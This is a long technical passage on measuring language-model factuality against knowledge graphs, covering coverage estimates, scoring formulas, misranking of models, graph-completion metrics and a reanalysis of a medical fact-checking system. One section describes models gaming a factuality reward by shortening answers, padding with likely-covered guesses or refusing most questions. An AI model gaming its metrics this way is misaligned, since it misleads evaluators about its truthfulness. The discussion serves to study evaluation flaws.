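Coverage is therefore probably between 46% and 64%. Halving the margin would take four times as many claims, ideally each from a different answer.

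The estimate leaves out the 20 unsettled claims. Their coverage may well be lower, since facts that are hard to verify elsewhere are probably less likely to be in the graph. If all 20 were true and missing from the graph, coverage would be 66/140, or 0.47. The evaluator should report that figure too.

The sources used to verify the claims also need to be independent of the graph. DBpedia, for example, is a graph extracted from Wikipedia. An evaluator who kept only the claims that Wikipedia confirms would overestimate DBpedia's coverage, because the sample would leave out true claims missing from both.

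The sample also has to come from the model's claims. Triples drawn from the graph would give 100% coverage, and a general list of facts might be about different subjects from the model's answers. For example, Ghosh and colleagues found 1.16 women for every man among GPTKB v1.5 entities with a stated gender, compared with about 0.2 in Wikidata. If a graph covers men and women unequally, a sample with the wrong balance will give the wrong coverage estimate.

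Searching by hand matters because a program can miss facts that are in the graph. Running the true claims through the pipeline gives roughly c × s, where s is the match rate. In a test in *Beyond Questions* (2026), a study of what language models know, the checker confirmed only 64.1% of 45,312 triples taken from its own reference material. The figure was 91.2% for triples from Wikipedia and 56.2% for those from other web pages, mostly because of failed retrieval and irrelevant or poor-quality triples. Treating 64.1% as the coverage would mean counting more than a third of the facts as missing, even though the reference contained all of them.

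### Breaking coverage down

A single coverage figure applies only to claims with the same mix of subjects as the sample. Suppose that half of the 120 true claims are about well-known people and half are about obscure ones. The graph contains 45 of the first 60 (75%) and 21 of the second 60 (35%). If 80% of another model's true claims are about obscure people, its expected coverage is:

c = 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.35 = 0.43

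This assumes that coverage within each group is the same for both models. The group estimates are also less certain than the overall one, with margins of about 11 and 12 percentage points.

Popularity is one of the most important ways to divide the sample. *Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation* (2026) notes that popular entities in DBpedia have more triples, and that people are more likely to have checked those triples. The study therefore examined random entities as well as the 1,000 and 10,000 most popular ones. A test that used only famous people would make the graph look more complete and more accurate than it is.

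Coverage can also vary by topic and region. When DeepSeek-V3 wrote articles for *LLMPEDIA* about the US civil rights movement, 17.4% of its claims were unverifiable on Wikipedia. For Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia, the figure was 24.8%. The false share was 2.3% for both topics, so they differed in the share of claims that could be checked against Wikipedia, though some of the extra unverifiable claims may have been false.

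For answers in several languages, the evaluator also needs to check whether the graph has entity names in each language. *PolyFact* (2026), a test of factual recall in 12 languages, dropped Wikidata's currency relation because none of the answer entities had labels in all 12. A missing label can lower the match rate without lowering coverage. For example, a triple about Japan's currency would still cover a claim written in Bengali, but a program searching for the Bengali name might not find it.

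Coverage by date needs a separate check because a graph's snapshot may be older than the model's training data. The evaluator can compare coverage for events before and after the snapshot. The evaluator can also separate facts that can change, such as a company's headquarters, from fixed ones, such as its founding year.

For facts that every subject must have, the evaluator can roughly estimate coverage without an outside sample. Everyone has a place of birth, and Freebase lacked one for 71% of its people, so it covered at most 29% of their birthplaces. This doesn't work for awards or spouses, because someone with none listed may never have won an award or married. The estimate also leaves out people missing from the graph altogether.

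### Treating some relations as complete

Some relations may be complete enough for a missing triple to count as evidence that a claim is false. Under a local closed-world assumption, the evaluator treats missing facts as false only for those relations and as unknown everywhere else. This would be sensible for national capitals but not for awards.

The partial completeness assumption treats the graph as complete for a given subject and relation if it already lists at least one value. This assumption fits employers poorly. *PolyFact* removed Wikidata's employer relation because people often have several employers, which makes any single correct answer arbitrary.

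The sample of true claims can test this assumption. Suppose it includes 20 claims about employers, and the graph lists at least one employer in every case but the claimed employer in only 12. An evaluator relying on the assumption would wrongly reject the other eight, an error rate of 40%, so the evaluator shouldn't use it for employers. If the assumption led to no wrong rejections among 20 claims about birthplaces, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 14%, because the sample is so small.

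Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Start from Zero*, propose a version based on pairs of entities, which they use to evaluate programs that predict missing triples. If the graph already links two entities by one relation, they treat any other relation between them as false unless the two relations are similar. They define similarity as:

sim(r, r′) = the larger of |P(r) ∩ P(r′)| ÷ |P(r)| and |P(r) ∩ P(r′)| ÷ |P(r′)|

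P(r) is the set of entity pairs linked by relation r, and the numerator of each fraction is the number of pairs linked by both relations. The similarity threshold is 0.8.

Suppose the graph lists Hart as an employee of the Nordvik laboratory, and a model correctly claims that she was its director. Across the graph, "director" links 50 pairs, "employer" links 1,000, and 45 pairs have both. The similarity is 45/50, or 0.90, so the claim remains unknown. If the graph recorded an employer link for only 30 of the 50 directors, the similarity would be 0.60 and the true claim would count as false. Missing triples can therefore make the rule fail, even though it is meant to allow for an incomplete graph.

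### KEA Explain's false alarms

Haskins and Adams suspected that missing entities had caused errors when they tested KEA Explain, which compares a graph of the model's text with one based on Wikidata. They used 238 passages that GPT-3 had written in the style of Wikipedia biographies, with human labels for each sentence. About 73% of the sentences contained inaccuracies. They compared their results with published scores for two other methods:

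| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEA Explain | 0.734 | 0.984 | 0.841 |
| AlignScore | 0.809 | 0.981 | 0.886 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.843 | 0.917 | 0.879 |

KEA Explain found nearly all the inaccurate sentences, but about 27% of the sentences it flagged were accurate. Haskins and Adams hypothesise that it failed to retrieve niche entities from Wikidata and treated the missing information as a sign of hallucination.

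This is plausible, but the results don't show that missing entities were the main cause. Flagging every sentence would have given a precision of about 0.73, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.84, almost the same as KEA Explain. The researchers chose the threshold with the highest F1, which favours flagging nearly everything when most sentences are inaccurate.

Their appendix gives a balanced accuracy of 0.523, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Since balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of accurate sentences that the program clears, that share is:

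2 × 0.523 − 0.984 = 0.062

The program therefore flagged about 94% of the accurate sentences. Checking Wikidata for the entities in those sentences would test whether missing entities caused the flags. If most of the entities had detailed items, the threshold or the graph comparison would be a more likely cause.

### Errors in the graph itself

A graph can also contain facts that are wrong. The researcher behind *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* used Wikidata to write questions about obscure subjects, then compared some of its facts with other web sources. The share that passed varied widely by relation:

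| Relation | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| River mouth | 100% |
| Founding year | About 95% |
| Founder | 75% |
| Creator of a sculpture | About 70% |
| Screenwriter | 50% |
| Headquarters | 25% |

These figures are rough because they come from only about 120 checks across all the relations, including some not shown here. They also concern obscure subjects, so they are not error rates for Wikidata as a whole. But the pattern makes sense, because a river's mouth rarely changes, whereas companies move, and Wikidata often still listed their old headquarters. Its screenwriter entries mixed up story credits with screenplay credits.

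Some of the problems were disputes or ambiguities. Wikidata has to place Cape Plaka, in Crimea, in one country, although Russia and Ukraine both claim the territory. The question "In what year was Putnam founded?" had a correct answer for the Putnam the researcher had in mind, but several places share that name.

Errors in the graph can reverse verdicts. Wikidata gave 2015 as the founding year of Makran Medical College, while Wikipedia gave 2017. If Wikipedia is right, an evaluator using Wikidata would mark the correct answer as contradicted and the incorrect one as attributable. The audit found that such errors had also made questions look harder than they were. After the researcher corrected five answers, all five questions moved from the hardest of seven difficulty levels to the fifth, because models had been giving the right answers.

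Benchmarks can have similar faults. In *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?*, two language models reviewed extracted facts that a benchmark had marked as wrong. They estimated that 15.8% of these facts from GPT-4.1 and 20.5% from a Qwen model were supported by the source document but missing from the benchmark's labels. When an extraction model and the benchmark linked a name to different entities, the reviewers judged the benchmark's link incorrect in about 64% of the sampled cases. People might have judged some cases differently, but the results are a good reason to check a sample of contradicted claims by hand before counting them all as the model's mistakes.

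## How missing facts inflate the hallucination rate and reorder models

If a graph covers 55% of a model's true claims, the other 45% count as unsupported even if the pipeline works perfectly. The final score combines the effect of these missing facts with matching errors and the model's own mistakes. A formula shows how much each contributes and why a more accurate model can get a worse score.

### A formula for the attributable rate

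A share p of the model's claims are true. The graph covers a share c of those, and the pipeline matches a share s of the covered ones, so true claims with a match make up p × c × s of all claims. The remaining 1 − p of the claims are false, and the pipeline wrongly accepts a share f of them. Adding the two groups gives the attributable rate:

A = p × c × s + (1 − p) × f

This relies on a few assumptions:

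- Every claim is either true or false, and the count includes no opinions and no claims that the splitter invented.
- The pipeline never accepts a true claim whose fact is missing from the graph.
- The values of c, s and f describe the claims being scored, not another model's claims or an easier test set.

The second assumption is unlikely to hold exactly, because a language model may accept weak evidence for a claim it would rate as true without any evidence. The formula doesn't require errors to be independent, because s is measured only on claims that the graph covers. The false-match rate f includes false claims that pass because the graph is wrong.

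Suppose that 95% of a model's claims are true (p = 0.95), and that tests of the graph and the pipeline give c = 0.60, s = 0.85 and f = 0.02. Then:

A = 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.486

The unsupported rate is therefore 51%, although only 5% of the claims are false. Out of 10,000 claims, the expected numbers are:

| Claims | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True, in the graph, matched | 4,845 | Attributable |
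| True, in the graph, not matched | 855 | Unsupported |
| True, missing from the graph | 3,800 | Unsupported |
| False, wrongly matched | 10 | Attributable |
| False, not matched | 490 | Unsupported |

Of the 5,145 unsupported claims, 4,655 (about 90%) are true. Most of these true claims are unsupported because the graph lacks the fact, and the rest because the pipeline failed to find it. A model that never made a mistake would still have an unsupported rate of 49%, so the model's errors account for only about two points of the 51% unsupported rate.

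If the second assumption failed and the pipeline accepted 5% of the true claims that the graph lacks, A would rise from 0.49 to 0.50. The unsupported rate would still be about ten times the real error rate.

The effect can be large even when every claim is true. In *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026) studied systems that fill in triples deliberately deleted from a graph. They used the deleted triples as an answer key to identify the correct additions, then checked whether any text supported them. Between 76% and 96% of the correct additions had no supporting passage. Since these additions are all correct, p = 1 and the formula reduces to A = c × s, which would be between 0.04 and 0.24 here.

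This test shows the same problem, although it checked graph facts against text rather than a model's text against a graph, and it was strict because a single passage had to state the whole fact. Kang and colleagues also built a system that rejects additions without enough support, and 24% to 50% of those it rejected were correct.

Rejections can also be less reliable than acceptances when the evidence is available. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, scored long answers with VeriScore, which checks each claim against web search results. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where their labels agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. They labelled a claim unsupported if the evidence could not settle it, so true claims missing from the search results don't explain the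 difference.

### Why real improvements barely show

If the truth rate in the example rises by one percentage point, A rises by only c × s − f, or 0.49 points. Halving the model's errors, from 5% to 2.5%, would lower the unsupported rate from 51.5% to 50.2%, a change that a reader could easily dismiss as noise.

Coverage has a larger effect. Raising c by one point raises A by p × s, or 0.81 points. A model with 95% true claims would score about the same as one with 90% true claims if the graph covered 57% of the first model's true claims and 60% of the second's. Few coverage estimates are precise enough to rule out a three-point difference.

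Smaller differences in the score also take more data to detect. Suppose an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the truth rate from 95% to 96%, at the usual 5% significance level. This would take about 6,700 claims from each model if people judged directly whether each claim was true, but about 163,000 with the attributable rate. Both figures assume independent claims, so real tests would need more.

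### How two models change places

With enough data, an evaluator can measure a small difference reliably, but the result will still be misleading if the graph covers the two models' claims unequally. In this example, one model answers questions about obscure subjects and the other about famous ones:

| | Obscure subjects | Famous subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Truth rate (p) | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Coverage (c) | 0.50 | 0.80 |
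| Match rate (s) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| False-match rate (f) | 0 | 0 |
| Attributable rate (A) | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Unsupported rate | 57% | 39% |
| Claims that are false | 5% | 15% |

The second model makes three times as many errors per claim but scores 18 points higher. More data wouldn't correct this, because these are the expected scores.

When f is zero and both models have the same match rate, their order depends only on p × c. The first model would need coverage above 0.85 × 0.80 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.72, to rank above the second. Its advantage in truthfulness can make up for a small difference in coverage, but not for the difference between 0.50 and 0.80.

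Amatya and colleagues found that the ranking of models changed when they changed the source of evidence. They trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with five methods meant to make it more factual, and compared the biographies the resulting models wrote. When they rechecked the claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote long answers.

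Both checks used the same biographies, so the models had not become less truthful. The Wikipedia passages supported only about two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Some of the loss may have come from failing to find the right passage in an article, which would lower s but not c. Either way, the evidence source changed the scores more than any of the five training methods did.

### When a comparison is sound

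Comparing two models is safest when they answer the same questions with similar claims, and the graph and pipeline treat those claims equally well. If c, s and f are the same for both models, the difference between their scores is:

A₁ − A₂ = (p₁ − p₂) × (c × s − f)

The more truthful model then has the higher expected score if c × s is greater than f, which is true of any reasonable pipeline unless the graph covers almost nothing. The scores still understate the difference between models. With the earlier values, a ten-point gap in truth rate would appear as 4.9 points.

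Asking the same questions isn't enough, because models can give different amounts of detail. Suppose two models are asked about the same scientist and everything they write is true. One gives five basic facts, for which coverage is 80%. The other gives the same five facts and 15 details about her career, for which coverage is 30%. With s = 0.90 and f = 0, the expected results are:

| | Short answer | Detailed answer |
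|---|---|---|
| Claims | 5 | 20 |
| Supported claims | 3.6 | 7.65 |
| A | 0.72 | 0.38 |

The detailed answer has more than twice as many supported claims but scores about half as much. Using the same procedure for every model doesn't solve this problem, because one model's claims can still be better documented than another's. *GraphLoom*, for instance, has this limitation even though it uses the same prompts, generation settings and claim-splitting method for every model when it measures unsupported claims. The evaluator could compare only the facts that both models mention, or ask questions that each require one specific fact.

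An evaluator can also use the score to compare two versions of a model, if both write about the same things. The evaluator needs to check this, because training a model to be more factual can change the length and content of its answers.

### What a developer would gain by optimising the score

A developer who trained a model only to raise its attributable rate could succeed without making it more truthful. Adding a claim raises the expected rate whenever its chance of being marked attributable is higher than the current rate, which is 0.486 in the earlier example. Here are two claims that the model could add:

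| | Obscure fact | Guess about a famous subject |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is true | 100% | 60% |
| Coverage if true | 30% | 95% |
| Chance of being marked attributable | 0.255 | 0.493 |
| Effect on the expected rate | Lowers it | Raises it |

The developer would get a better score if the model left out the fact it knows and included the guess, which has a 40% chance of being false. Padding an answer with familiar facts would improve the score even more.

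Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) saw similar behaviour in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, where they used support from web pages as a training reward. Rewarding only the share of supported claims led to much shorter, less detailed answers, because one correct fact is much easier to produce than 50. Rewarding detail as well could also encourage correct but irrelevant facts. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes wrote that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

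They therefore combined three rewards:

reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × R

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total. R is 1 if a language model picks the answer over a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control the influence of detail and overall quality. Across six benchmarks, the trained model's hallucination rate fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points, and the number of supported facts per answer rose by 23%.

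Amatya and colleagues did not reproduce that joint improvement. The share of supported claims in biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, but the average number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. They used only about a tenth of the original training steps, so this is weak evidence against the method.

The reward also tended to be higher for answers with more supported but irrelevant claims. Such claims appeared in 36% of that model's biographies, the low end of the 36% to 46% range across all the models that wrote long answers, so the training doesn't seem to have made them more common. A model could exploit the reward by including such claims, but the result doesn't show that this one learned to do so.

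Answering less can raise a score too. One of the five methods, FAITH, shortened biographies to a few words, with an average of 0.4 supported claims each, compared with 12.0 for the untrained model. It still had the highest share of supported claims, 37.4% compared with 35.1%. On a second set of questions, most of its answers contained no claims at all. It scored 10.1% when the researchers counted those answers as zero and 78.1% when they excluded them.

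Refusing to answer had a similar effect in a test of KnowRL, another of the methods. Its published model declined 93% of 500 short factual questions, while the model it was built from declined 10.2%. Correct answers fell from nine to two, but accuracy on attempted questions rose from 2.0% to 5.7%. An attributable rate that excludes refusals can improve in the same way, so the evaluator needs to report refusals and the number of supported claims alongside it.

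### Missing answers in tests of graph completion

Missing facts also distort tests of systems that predict new triples for a knowledge graph. The system receives a query such as "What sports were included in the 1956 Summer Olympics?" and ranks every entity in the graph as a possible answer. The usual score, mean reciprocal rank (MRR), averages 1/rank over the known answers, so first place contributes 1 and fifth place contributes 1/5. Known answers don't count against each other, but a true answer missing from the graph counts as a mistake if it ranks above a known one.

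Yang, Lin and Zhang (2022) used the Olympics query as an example in *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption*. The test data listed two answers, swimming and sailing, and a system called BetaE ranked both fifth, for a score of 20%. The four entries above them, water polo, boxing, dressage and show jumping, were also correct. The researchers checked the first 30 predictions by hand and added six missing answers, which raised the score to 82%.

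The two percentages are averages over different sets of answers. The 20% covers only swimming and sailing, while the 82% covers all eight sports, including canoe sprint in third place and cycling in fourth. After the correction, swimming and sailing both ranked first, so their average rose from 20% to 100%.

Yang and colleagues then analysed the problem mathematically. In their model, a query has N true answers, and each is missing from the test data with probability β. The system recognises each true answer with probability ℓ, which they call its strength, and ranks the answers it recognises above the rest in random order. If missing answers are unrelated to the ones the system recognises, the expected score is approximately:

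MRR ≈ (ln ℓ + ln β + ln(N + 2) + 0.577) ÷ (β × (N + 1))

The score depends on the logarithm of strength, so it flattens as the system improves. A stronger system recognises more of the known answers, but also more of the missing ones, which push the known ones down the ranking. With N = 43 and β = 0.35, raising ℓ from 0.5 to 1 increases the expected MRR only from 0.17 to 0.22. Even a perfect system would score far below 1.

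Random variation can then put the weaker of two systems first. For Q queries, they estimate the chance of this as:

P(wrong order) = Ψ(−√Q × ln(1 + Δℓ ÷ ℓ) ÷ (β × (N + 1) × √(V₁ + V₂)))

Δℓ is the difference in strength, V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the two systems' scores on a single query, and Ψ is the cumulative normal distribution. According to the paper, with ℓ = 0.7 and a variance of 0.0074, keeping the risk at 5% takes 1,140 queries for a difference of 0.05 and 28,500 for a difference of 0.01. But putting those values into the formula gives a risk of about 10%. Reducing it to 5% would take roughly 1,900 and 47,000 queries, respectively.

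More queries don't help if the missing answers are related to which answers a system recognises. Yang and colleagues extended the formula to include a correlation between an answer being missing and the system recognising it. With the same N and β as before, two systems that each recognise 70% of all true answers would have expected scores of 0.24 and 0.16 if their correlations were −0.2 and +0.2 respectively. The first would outscore a perfect system, which would score 0.22, because it recognises fewer of the missing answers that could push the known ones down the ranking.

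The researchers needed a graph with no missing facts to test the theory, so they generated artificial family trees with 6,004 people and 192,532 relationships. They trained 18 versions of four systems and scored them with all the test answers and with some removed. The scores flattened as predicted, and some stronger systems scored lower than weaker ones. The test included only queries with at least ten true answers, where missing answers are especially likely to compete with known ones.

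### What carries over to the attributable rate

An attributable rate comes from labeling each claim separately, so a missing fact affects only the claim that needs it, whereas in a ranking a missing answer lowers the score of other answers. The rate is therefore linear in p, not logarithmic, and each extra point of truthfulness adds the same c × s − f whether the model is weak or strong. Yang and colleagues' query numbers and misranking formula also don't apply to attributable rates.

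Three of their conclusions have counterparts here. A perfect model scores below 1, because its attributable rate is c × s. Small real differences can disappear in random variation, because the factor c × s − f shrinks them. And if the graph lacks more of what one model knows than of what another knows, the expected scores can be in the wrong order, as in the example of obscure and famous subjects.

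A test by Lv, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Pre-trained Models Benefit Knowledge Graph Completion?*, is closer to an attributable rate because it considers only each system's first answer. They compared systems built on language models, which bring in knowledge from text, with systems such as TuckER that learn from the graph. These are the results on a dataset taken from Wikidata:

| System | First answer in the graph | First answer judged correct by people |
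|---|---|---|
| TuckER | 18.3% | 33.0% |
| KG-BERT (language model) | 11.9% | 35.5% |
| LP-RP-RR (language model) | 13.8% | 38.0% |

Both language-model systems ranked below TuckER when only answers in the graph counted as correct, but above it when people checked the answers. The human-checked order is uncertain because the percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests samples of about 200. With samples that small, leads of 2.5 and 5 points could be due to chance. But many correct answers were clearly missing from the graph, and more of them came from the systems that drew on outside knowledge. A language model answering from memory is likely to have the same disadvantage.

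The effect was much smaller when the systems only had to judge whether given triples were true. In that task, about 5% of the triples labelled false were true, compared with more than 30% of the first answers marked wrong against the graph. The evaluator had chosen the triples, so the systems had less opportunity to go beyond the graph.

*Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Moon, Kang and Ko, 2026) builds on Yang and colleagues' analysis. In one of its examples, a system had to name places in Quebec, and the answer being tested was the town of Rosemère. Rosemère ranked 146th at first and ninth after the researchers removed 137 known correct answers. Seven of the eight places still above it were also in Quebec, but the data didn't record that, so its true rank was second.

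The scoring method PROBE has two settings. One controls how quickly the score falls as an answer moves down the ranking, and the other gives more weight to facts about less common entities and relations. The second setting can change which system scores higher. On a benchmark taken from Freebase, TuckER scored 0.353 and pLogicNet 0.324 when every fact had equal weight, but with the strongest weighting towards less common entities and relations, pLogicNet scored 0.110 and TuckER 0.098.

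Moon and colleagues also scored ten versions of two systems on the artificial family trees, once with all the test facts and once with 75% of them. They report that PROBE preserved the systems' order better than the existing scores did. This is encouraging, but they did not test gaps correlated with what a system knows, the kind that extra queries can't fix.

The first setting doesn't apply to an attributable rate, because the rate doesn't rank anything. Weighting claims by popularity could stop famous subjects from dominating the average, but it would not add missing facts to the graph. If the graph contains 80% of true claims about famous people and 30% of those about obscure people, giving the obscure group more weight would lower the score of an accurate model. PROBE also measures an entity's popularity by how many of the graph's triples include it, so a famous person who appears in few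 triples would count as obscure.

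## A test with two medical knowledge graphs

Scoring the same answers with two graphs, one with many gaps and one with few, should show how much missing facts affect the score. Ji and colleagues ran a similar test with MedRAGChecker, their system for checking medical answers. Using retrieved text alone, it classed 29.2% of claims as hallucinations. Adding DRKG, a graph built to find new uses for existing drugs, raised the rate to 34.2%, while adding BioPortal, a collection of biomedical ontologies, lowered it to 25.2%. DRKG covered 62.7% of the entity pairs in the claims, and BioPortal covered 94.2%. The paper's figures suggest causes other than coverage for the nine-point difference between the graphs, though Ji and colleagues conclude that coverage caused it.

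### How the system scores a claim

The questions come from four collections: PubMedQA (research questions taken from article titles), MedQuAD (consumer questions from US government health websites), LiveQA (questions the public sent to the National Library of Medicine) and MedRedQA (questions from a medical forum on Reddit). Three small medical models, Med-Qwen2-7B, Med42-Llama3-8B and Meditron3-8B, answer them using retrieved passages. A splitter then turns each answer into triples, making the over-splitting and under-splitting errors described earlier.

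A text checker then compares each claim with the passages and gives a probability to each of three labels: entailed, neutral and contradicted. GPT-4.1 can do this, but the headline figures come from "student" checkers, smaller models trained to copy GPT-4.1's labels. The hallucination rate is the share of claims labelled contradicted, so it is a strict rate and not 1 − A.

To match a claim to a graph, the system looks for entities and a relation whose names resemble the claim's subject, object and relation. It combines the three similarities into a linking score between 0 and 1 and keeps the best candidate if it scores at least 0.5. Similar names can be misleading in medicine, where different diseases such as "type 1 diabetes" and "type 2 diabetes" may differ by only one character.

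When people checked 100 claims that the system had linked to DRKG, the subject was right in 78%, the object in 76% and the relation in 89.2%. All three were therefore right in at most 76% of the claims, and possibly in as few as 43%. The paper also reports that 82% of the triples were plausible, so plausibility must be a looser test than getting all three parts right.

For DRKG, a method called TransE estimates how plausible the linked triple is. It represents entities and relations as lists of numbers, arranged so that subject plus relation lands close to the object in a true triple. If d is the remaining distance, then:

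plausibility = 1 ÷ (1 + e^d)

graph score = (1 − α) × plausibility + α × linking score

logit(support) = β × logit(text score) + (1 − β) × logit(graph score)

Here logit(x) is ln(x ÷ (1 − x)), the text score is the probability of "entailed", and the weights α and β are tuned on a separate set of claims. If the system can't link a claim to the graph, it keeps the text verdict.

BioPortal's scores come from a different method, and its best results also use a gating rule that was not applied to DRKG. Under this rule, the graph can change a verdict only when it strongly contradicts a confident text verdict.

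### How a weak graph score becomes a contradiction

A distance can't be negative, so TransE's plausibility never exceeds 0.5. If the text score is 0.93, the two sources have equal weight and α is zero, even a perfect TransE score would reduce the claim's support to 0.78. Ji and colleagues describe an optional correction that stretches the graph scores to fill the range from 0 to 1. This removes the 0.5 limit but pushes the lowest scores close to zero, whether or not those claims are false.

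Lower support can turn into a contradiction because the system adjusts only the "entailed" label and leaves the balance between the other two as it was. Take a claim to which the text checker gives these probabilities, with a graph score of 0.2 and equal weights:

| Label | Text alone | With the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Neutral | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Contradicted | 0.40 | 0.53 |

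The second column is based on the assumption that the other two labels share the remaining probability in the same proportions as before. The verdict changes from entailed to contradicted, even though nothing in the graph conflicts with the claim. A low score may only mean that DRKG has few facts about the drug. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, notes that researchers routinely misread low path-based graph scores as evidence that a claim is false.

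Sometimes a lower score is exactly what the system should produce. In an example from the paper, the text checker gives 0.93 to the claim that aspirin is recommended for fever in children with viral infections. The graph links aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a dangerous condition that can affect such children, and the support falls to 0.20. (The example uses a graph score of −0.70, which the formula can't accept, so it illustrates the aim and not the actual calculation.)

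The published results also suggest that some neutral claims became contradictions. With GPT-4.1 as the checker, the entailed and contradicted shares under DRKG add up to exactly 100% for three of the four models in the paper's first version, which leaves no neutral claims. For one of them, PMC-LLaMA-13B, contradictions rose from 38.8% to 77.8%. Only 23.2% of its claims had been entailed before, so at least 15.8 points of that rise must have come from neutral claims. The rule the paper describes can't produce this change, because the graph never affects whether neutral or contradicted ranks higher. The system may have counted every claim without enough support as contradicted, which would be the closed-world assumption again.

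With the student checkers, whether DRKG seems to help depends on the rate used. Across the three main models, the entailed share rose from 60.8% to 62.2%, so the unsupported rate fell from 39.2% to 37.8%, but the contradicted share also rose over the same claims.

### What the coverage figures count

Ji and colleagues report two kinds of coverage. Node coverage concerns whether the linker can find a claim's entities in the graph, while pair coverage requires it to match the subject and object together. The gap can be large. For Med-Qwen2-7B's answers to LiveQA, node coverage was 84.2% and pair coverage 51.3%. These are the averages for DRKG over the four question sets:

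| Model | Node coverage | Pair coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Med-Qwen2-7B | 87.6% | 55.7% |
| Med42-Llama3-8B | 87.4% | 75.4% |
| Meditron3-8B | 83.1% | 56.9% |
| Average | 86.0% | 62.7% |

Med-Qwen2-7B and Med42-Llama3-8B have almost the same node coverage but differ by 20 points in pair coverage. Someone who checked only whether DRKG contained the drugs and diseases would have expected it to work equally well for both models.

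Even pair coverage differs from c, because it includes false claims and because two entities can be connected by a relation other than the one claimed. For example, a drug may be connected to a disease because it treats the disease or because it causes it. Wrong links also inflate the figure. If the accuracy found in the 100 checked claims applied throughout, at most about 48% of claims (0.627 × 0.76) would have a correct DRKG triple.

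### Where the nine points come from

The student checkers' contradiction rates show why the headline figures don't match the main results:

| Model | Text alone | With DRKG |
|---|---|---|
| Med-Qwen2-7B | 20.7% | 10.4% |
| Med42-Llama3-8B | 24.3% | 25.7% |
| Meditron3-8B | 14.6% | 27.3% |
| Average of these three | 19.9% | 21.1% |
| PMC-LLaMA-13B | 57.3% | 73.4% |
| Average of all four | 29.2% | 34.2% |

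The headline figures for text alone and DRKG are exactly the averages across all four models. The first version of the paper, from January 2026, tested only DRKG and included PMC-LLaMA-13B in its main results. The revised version added BioPortal and excluded that model from the main comparison, but those headline figures still include it. DRKG's pair coverage of 62.7% excludes the model and would fall to 56.7% if it were included.

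For BioPortal, the three-model average is 20.4% without gating and 15.0% with it. The paper gives no BioPortal result for PMC-LLaMA-13B, but the headline of 25.2% would be a four-model average with gating if that model's rate was about 55.8%:

(3 × 15.0 + 55.8) ÷ 4 = 25.2

This is plausible, because gating leaves most text verdicts unchanged and the model's text-only rate was 57.3%. If it is right, the excluded model accounts for 4.4 of the nine points.

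Among the other three models, the rate is 6.1 points lower with gated BioPortal than with DRKG. Replacing DRKG with ungated BioPortal lowers it by only 0.7 points, from 21.1% to 20.4%, and turning on the gate lowers it by another 5.4. If coverage explained the whole effect of changing graphs, it would account for about a ninth of the total drop. It probably explains less, since the scoring method changed at the same time, but its effect could also be larger than 0.7 points if the scoring change partly offset it.

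The results for individual models are also hard to explain by coverage. DRKG halved the rate for Med-Qwen2-7B and nearly doubled it for Meditron3-8B, though it covered almost the same share of pairs for both (55.7% and 56.9%).

The fallback rule is another problem for the conclusion. An unlinked claim keeps its text verdict, so a graph that covered nothing would leave the rate at the text-only 29.2%. Gaps in coverage can therefore only weaken a graph's effect, in either direction. They can't explain why DRKG raised the rate above the text-only figure while BioPortal lowered it. The DRKG comparison also includes only claims that the system had linked to DRKG, so unlinked claims don't enter the rate at all.

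Missing facts could well have still produced some false contradictions, because TransE may rate a true claim about a drug and a disease as implausible if DRKG contains both but lacks the triple that joins them. Wrong links, badly scaled scores and real errors by the models could all produce the same pattern, and pair coverage can't separate these causes.

### What the human check supports

The answers are the same in every condition, so a lower hallucination rate isn't evidence of better checking. If a gated graph cancels a correct contradiction, the rate falls even though the checker has become worse. Ji and colleagues therefore asked people to judge claims whose verdict had changed when the system added a graph. Verdicts with the graph matched people's judgments 69.8% of the time, compared with 63.4% for verdicts from text alone.

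The first version of the paper has the same two percentages, so they describe changes made by DRKG, the graph that raised the hallucination rate. They are some evidence that DRKG improved the verdicts, but they are not evidence that BioPortal did better.

The two agreement rates add up to 133.2%, so at least 33.2% of the claims in this sample of changed verdicts must have had the same label in both conditions. When two labels differ, at most one can match the human label, so the rates would add up to no more than 100% if every label had changed. The sample could include claims with unchanged labels because the researchers also counted a verdict as changed when the claim crossed the threshold for being supported.

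They add that 31% of the changes were corrections. If this means 31% of the sampled claims, the net gain of 6.4 points implies that the graph also introduced errors in about 24.6%, or roughly four new errors for every five corrections. With so many changes in both directions, it would take about 520 claims to distinguish a 6.4-point gain from chance at the 5% level. The judges also relied only on the retrieved passages, so if the graph correctly rejected a claim that the passages supported, they would have marked the rejection as a mistake.

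The rates can change a lot depending on which model checks the claims. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o gave the same label to 96.2% of claims on PubMedQA but only 32.1% on MedRedQA. For Med-Qwen2-7B's answers to MedRedQA, GPT-4.1 found 52.1% of claims contradicted and GPT-4o found 5.6%. Each question set makes up a quarter of the average, so switching the checker here would move that model's overall rate by 11.6 points, more than the difference attributed to coverage. The students learned from GPT-4.1's labels, but their combined F1 score for contradictions against those labels was only 41.3%.

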